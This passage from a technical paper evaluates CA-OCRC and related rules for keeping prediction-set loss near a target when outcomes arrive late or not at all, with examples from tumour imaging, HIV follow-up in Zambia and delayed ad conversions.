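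The simple rule records an outcome only if it arrives within K − 1 rounds. With four places in the tumour task, this happens for about four of the 2,151 images. With one place, almost no outcomes arrived in time and the loss stayed close to 1. CA-OCRC occasionally follows a case long enough to record a slow outcome, and its loss moved towards the target even with one place. Part of its advantage may come from the known losses of empty and full sets, which the simple rule did not use.

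Knowing the delay distribution helped in the tasks with independent delays. With four follow-up places in the tumour task, the formula for unknown delays selects about one image in 130 for follow-up, while the formula for known delays selects about one in 30. The known-delay version generally converged faster, and with 32 places its tumour masks were about as small as those with unlimited follow-up. Its advantage in mask size shrank as the mean delay approached the maximum.

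Another variant drew follow-up times from the delay distribution itself. In the tumour task this would have required about 23 follow-up places on average, so 16 or fewer filled up too often. With four or fewer, the loss exceeded the target. This variant's masks were small only because they left out too much of the tumour.

The rule designed for independent delays became unreliable when delays were correlated. In the image task, its loss stayed above the 2% target with one or two places. With four places, it worked when the correlation lasted up to about ten rounds, but its loss approached twice the target when the correlation lasted much longer. This is probably because a run of long delays keeps all the places occupied, so the system turns away many cases in a row.

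The rule for unknown delays kept the loss close to the target at every correlation length tested. With one follow-up place, it converged slowly and varied widely between runs, as expected when its formula allows follow-up of only about 13 of the 20,000 images. With four places, its loss was similar to that with unlimited follow-up, but its sets were larger. Wang and Simeone found a higher p, by searching with the outcomes already known, that gave sets as small as those with unlimited follow-up.

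In the beam task, the same cautious rule needed at least two follow-up places to approach its target. Its sets contained about seven of the 11 beams when there was only one place, and were about as small as with unlimited follow-up when there were eight or more. The rule for independent delays missed the target with four places or fewer.

### Outcomes that never arrive because of what they are

The weights in CA-OCRC correct for the system's own choices, which have known probabilities, but not for patients who stop attending because they have become ill.

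*Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* shows how large this effect can be. In four provinces of Zambia, clinics had lost contact with 17% of patients on HIV treatment. Researchers tried to trace 2,892 of the 28,111 lost patients and established whether 2,163 of them were alive. About 17% of the lost patients had died, while according to routine records only 1% of all patients had. Including the traced outcomes raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0%. A threshold tuned to the clinics' records would have appeared to meet a 2% target.

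Late outcomes are less of a problem than missing ones. The guarantee for unknown delays still holds if failures take longer to appear than successes, as long as every outcome arrives within d rounds. In online advertising, for example, a click is visible at once, but the absence of a click can be confirmed only after a wait, as Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*.

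If d is too short, however, slow outcomes are missed. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) describes data in which about 13% of conversions, such as purchases, happened more than two weeks after the advertisement was shown. A system that stops following users after two weeks would not record them. The version of CA-OCRC for known delays can also end follow-up early. It then gives more weight to the outcomes it has observed, which is correct only if early and late outcomes have the same average loss.

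The data cannot show whether patients left for reasons related to their outcomes. *Optimizing Use of Real‐World Data in Regulatory Decision Making for Medical Devices* therefore suggests repeating the analysis under worst-case and best-case assumptions about the missing patients. *Survival Analysis Part IV* notes that this approach works best when few patients are missing, which is also when the possible bias is small.

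A learner that only has to find the best of several options can tolerate some missing outcomes. Lancewicki and colleagues widen the uncertainty range around each option to allow for them. If one treatment works 20 percentage points more often than another and 5% of the outcomes for each are missing, the missing outcomes cannot reverse the ranking. *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) proves regret bounds that do not require any reports from the best option. But a threshold has to keep the loss itself near α, so a missing 5% of outcomes can matter even when they would not change the ranking.
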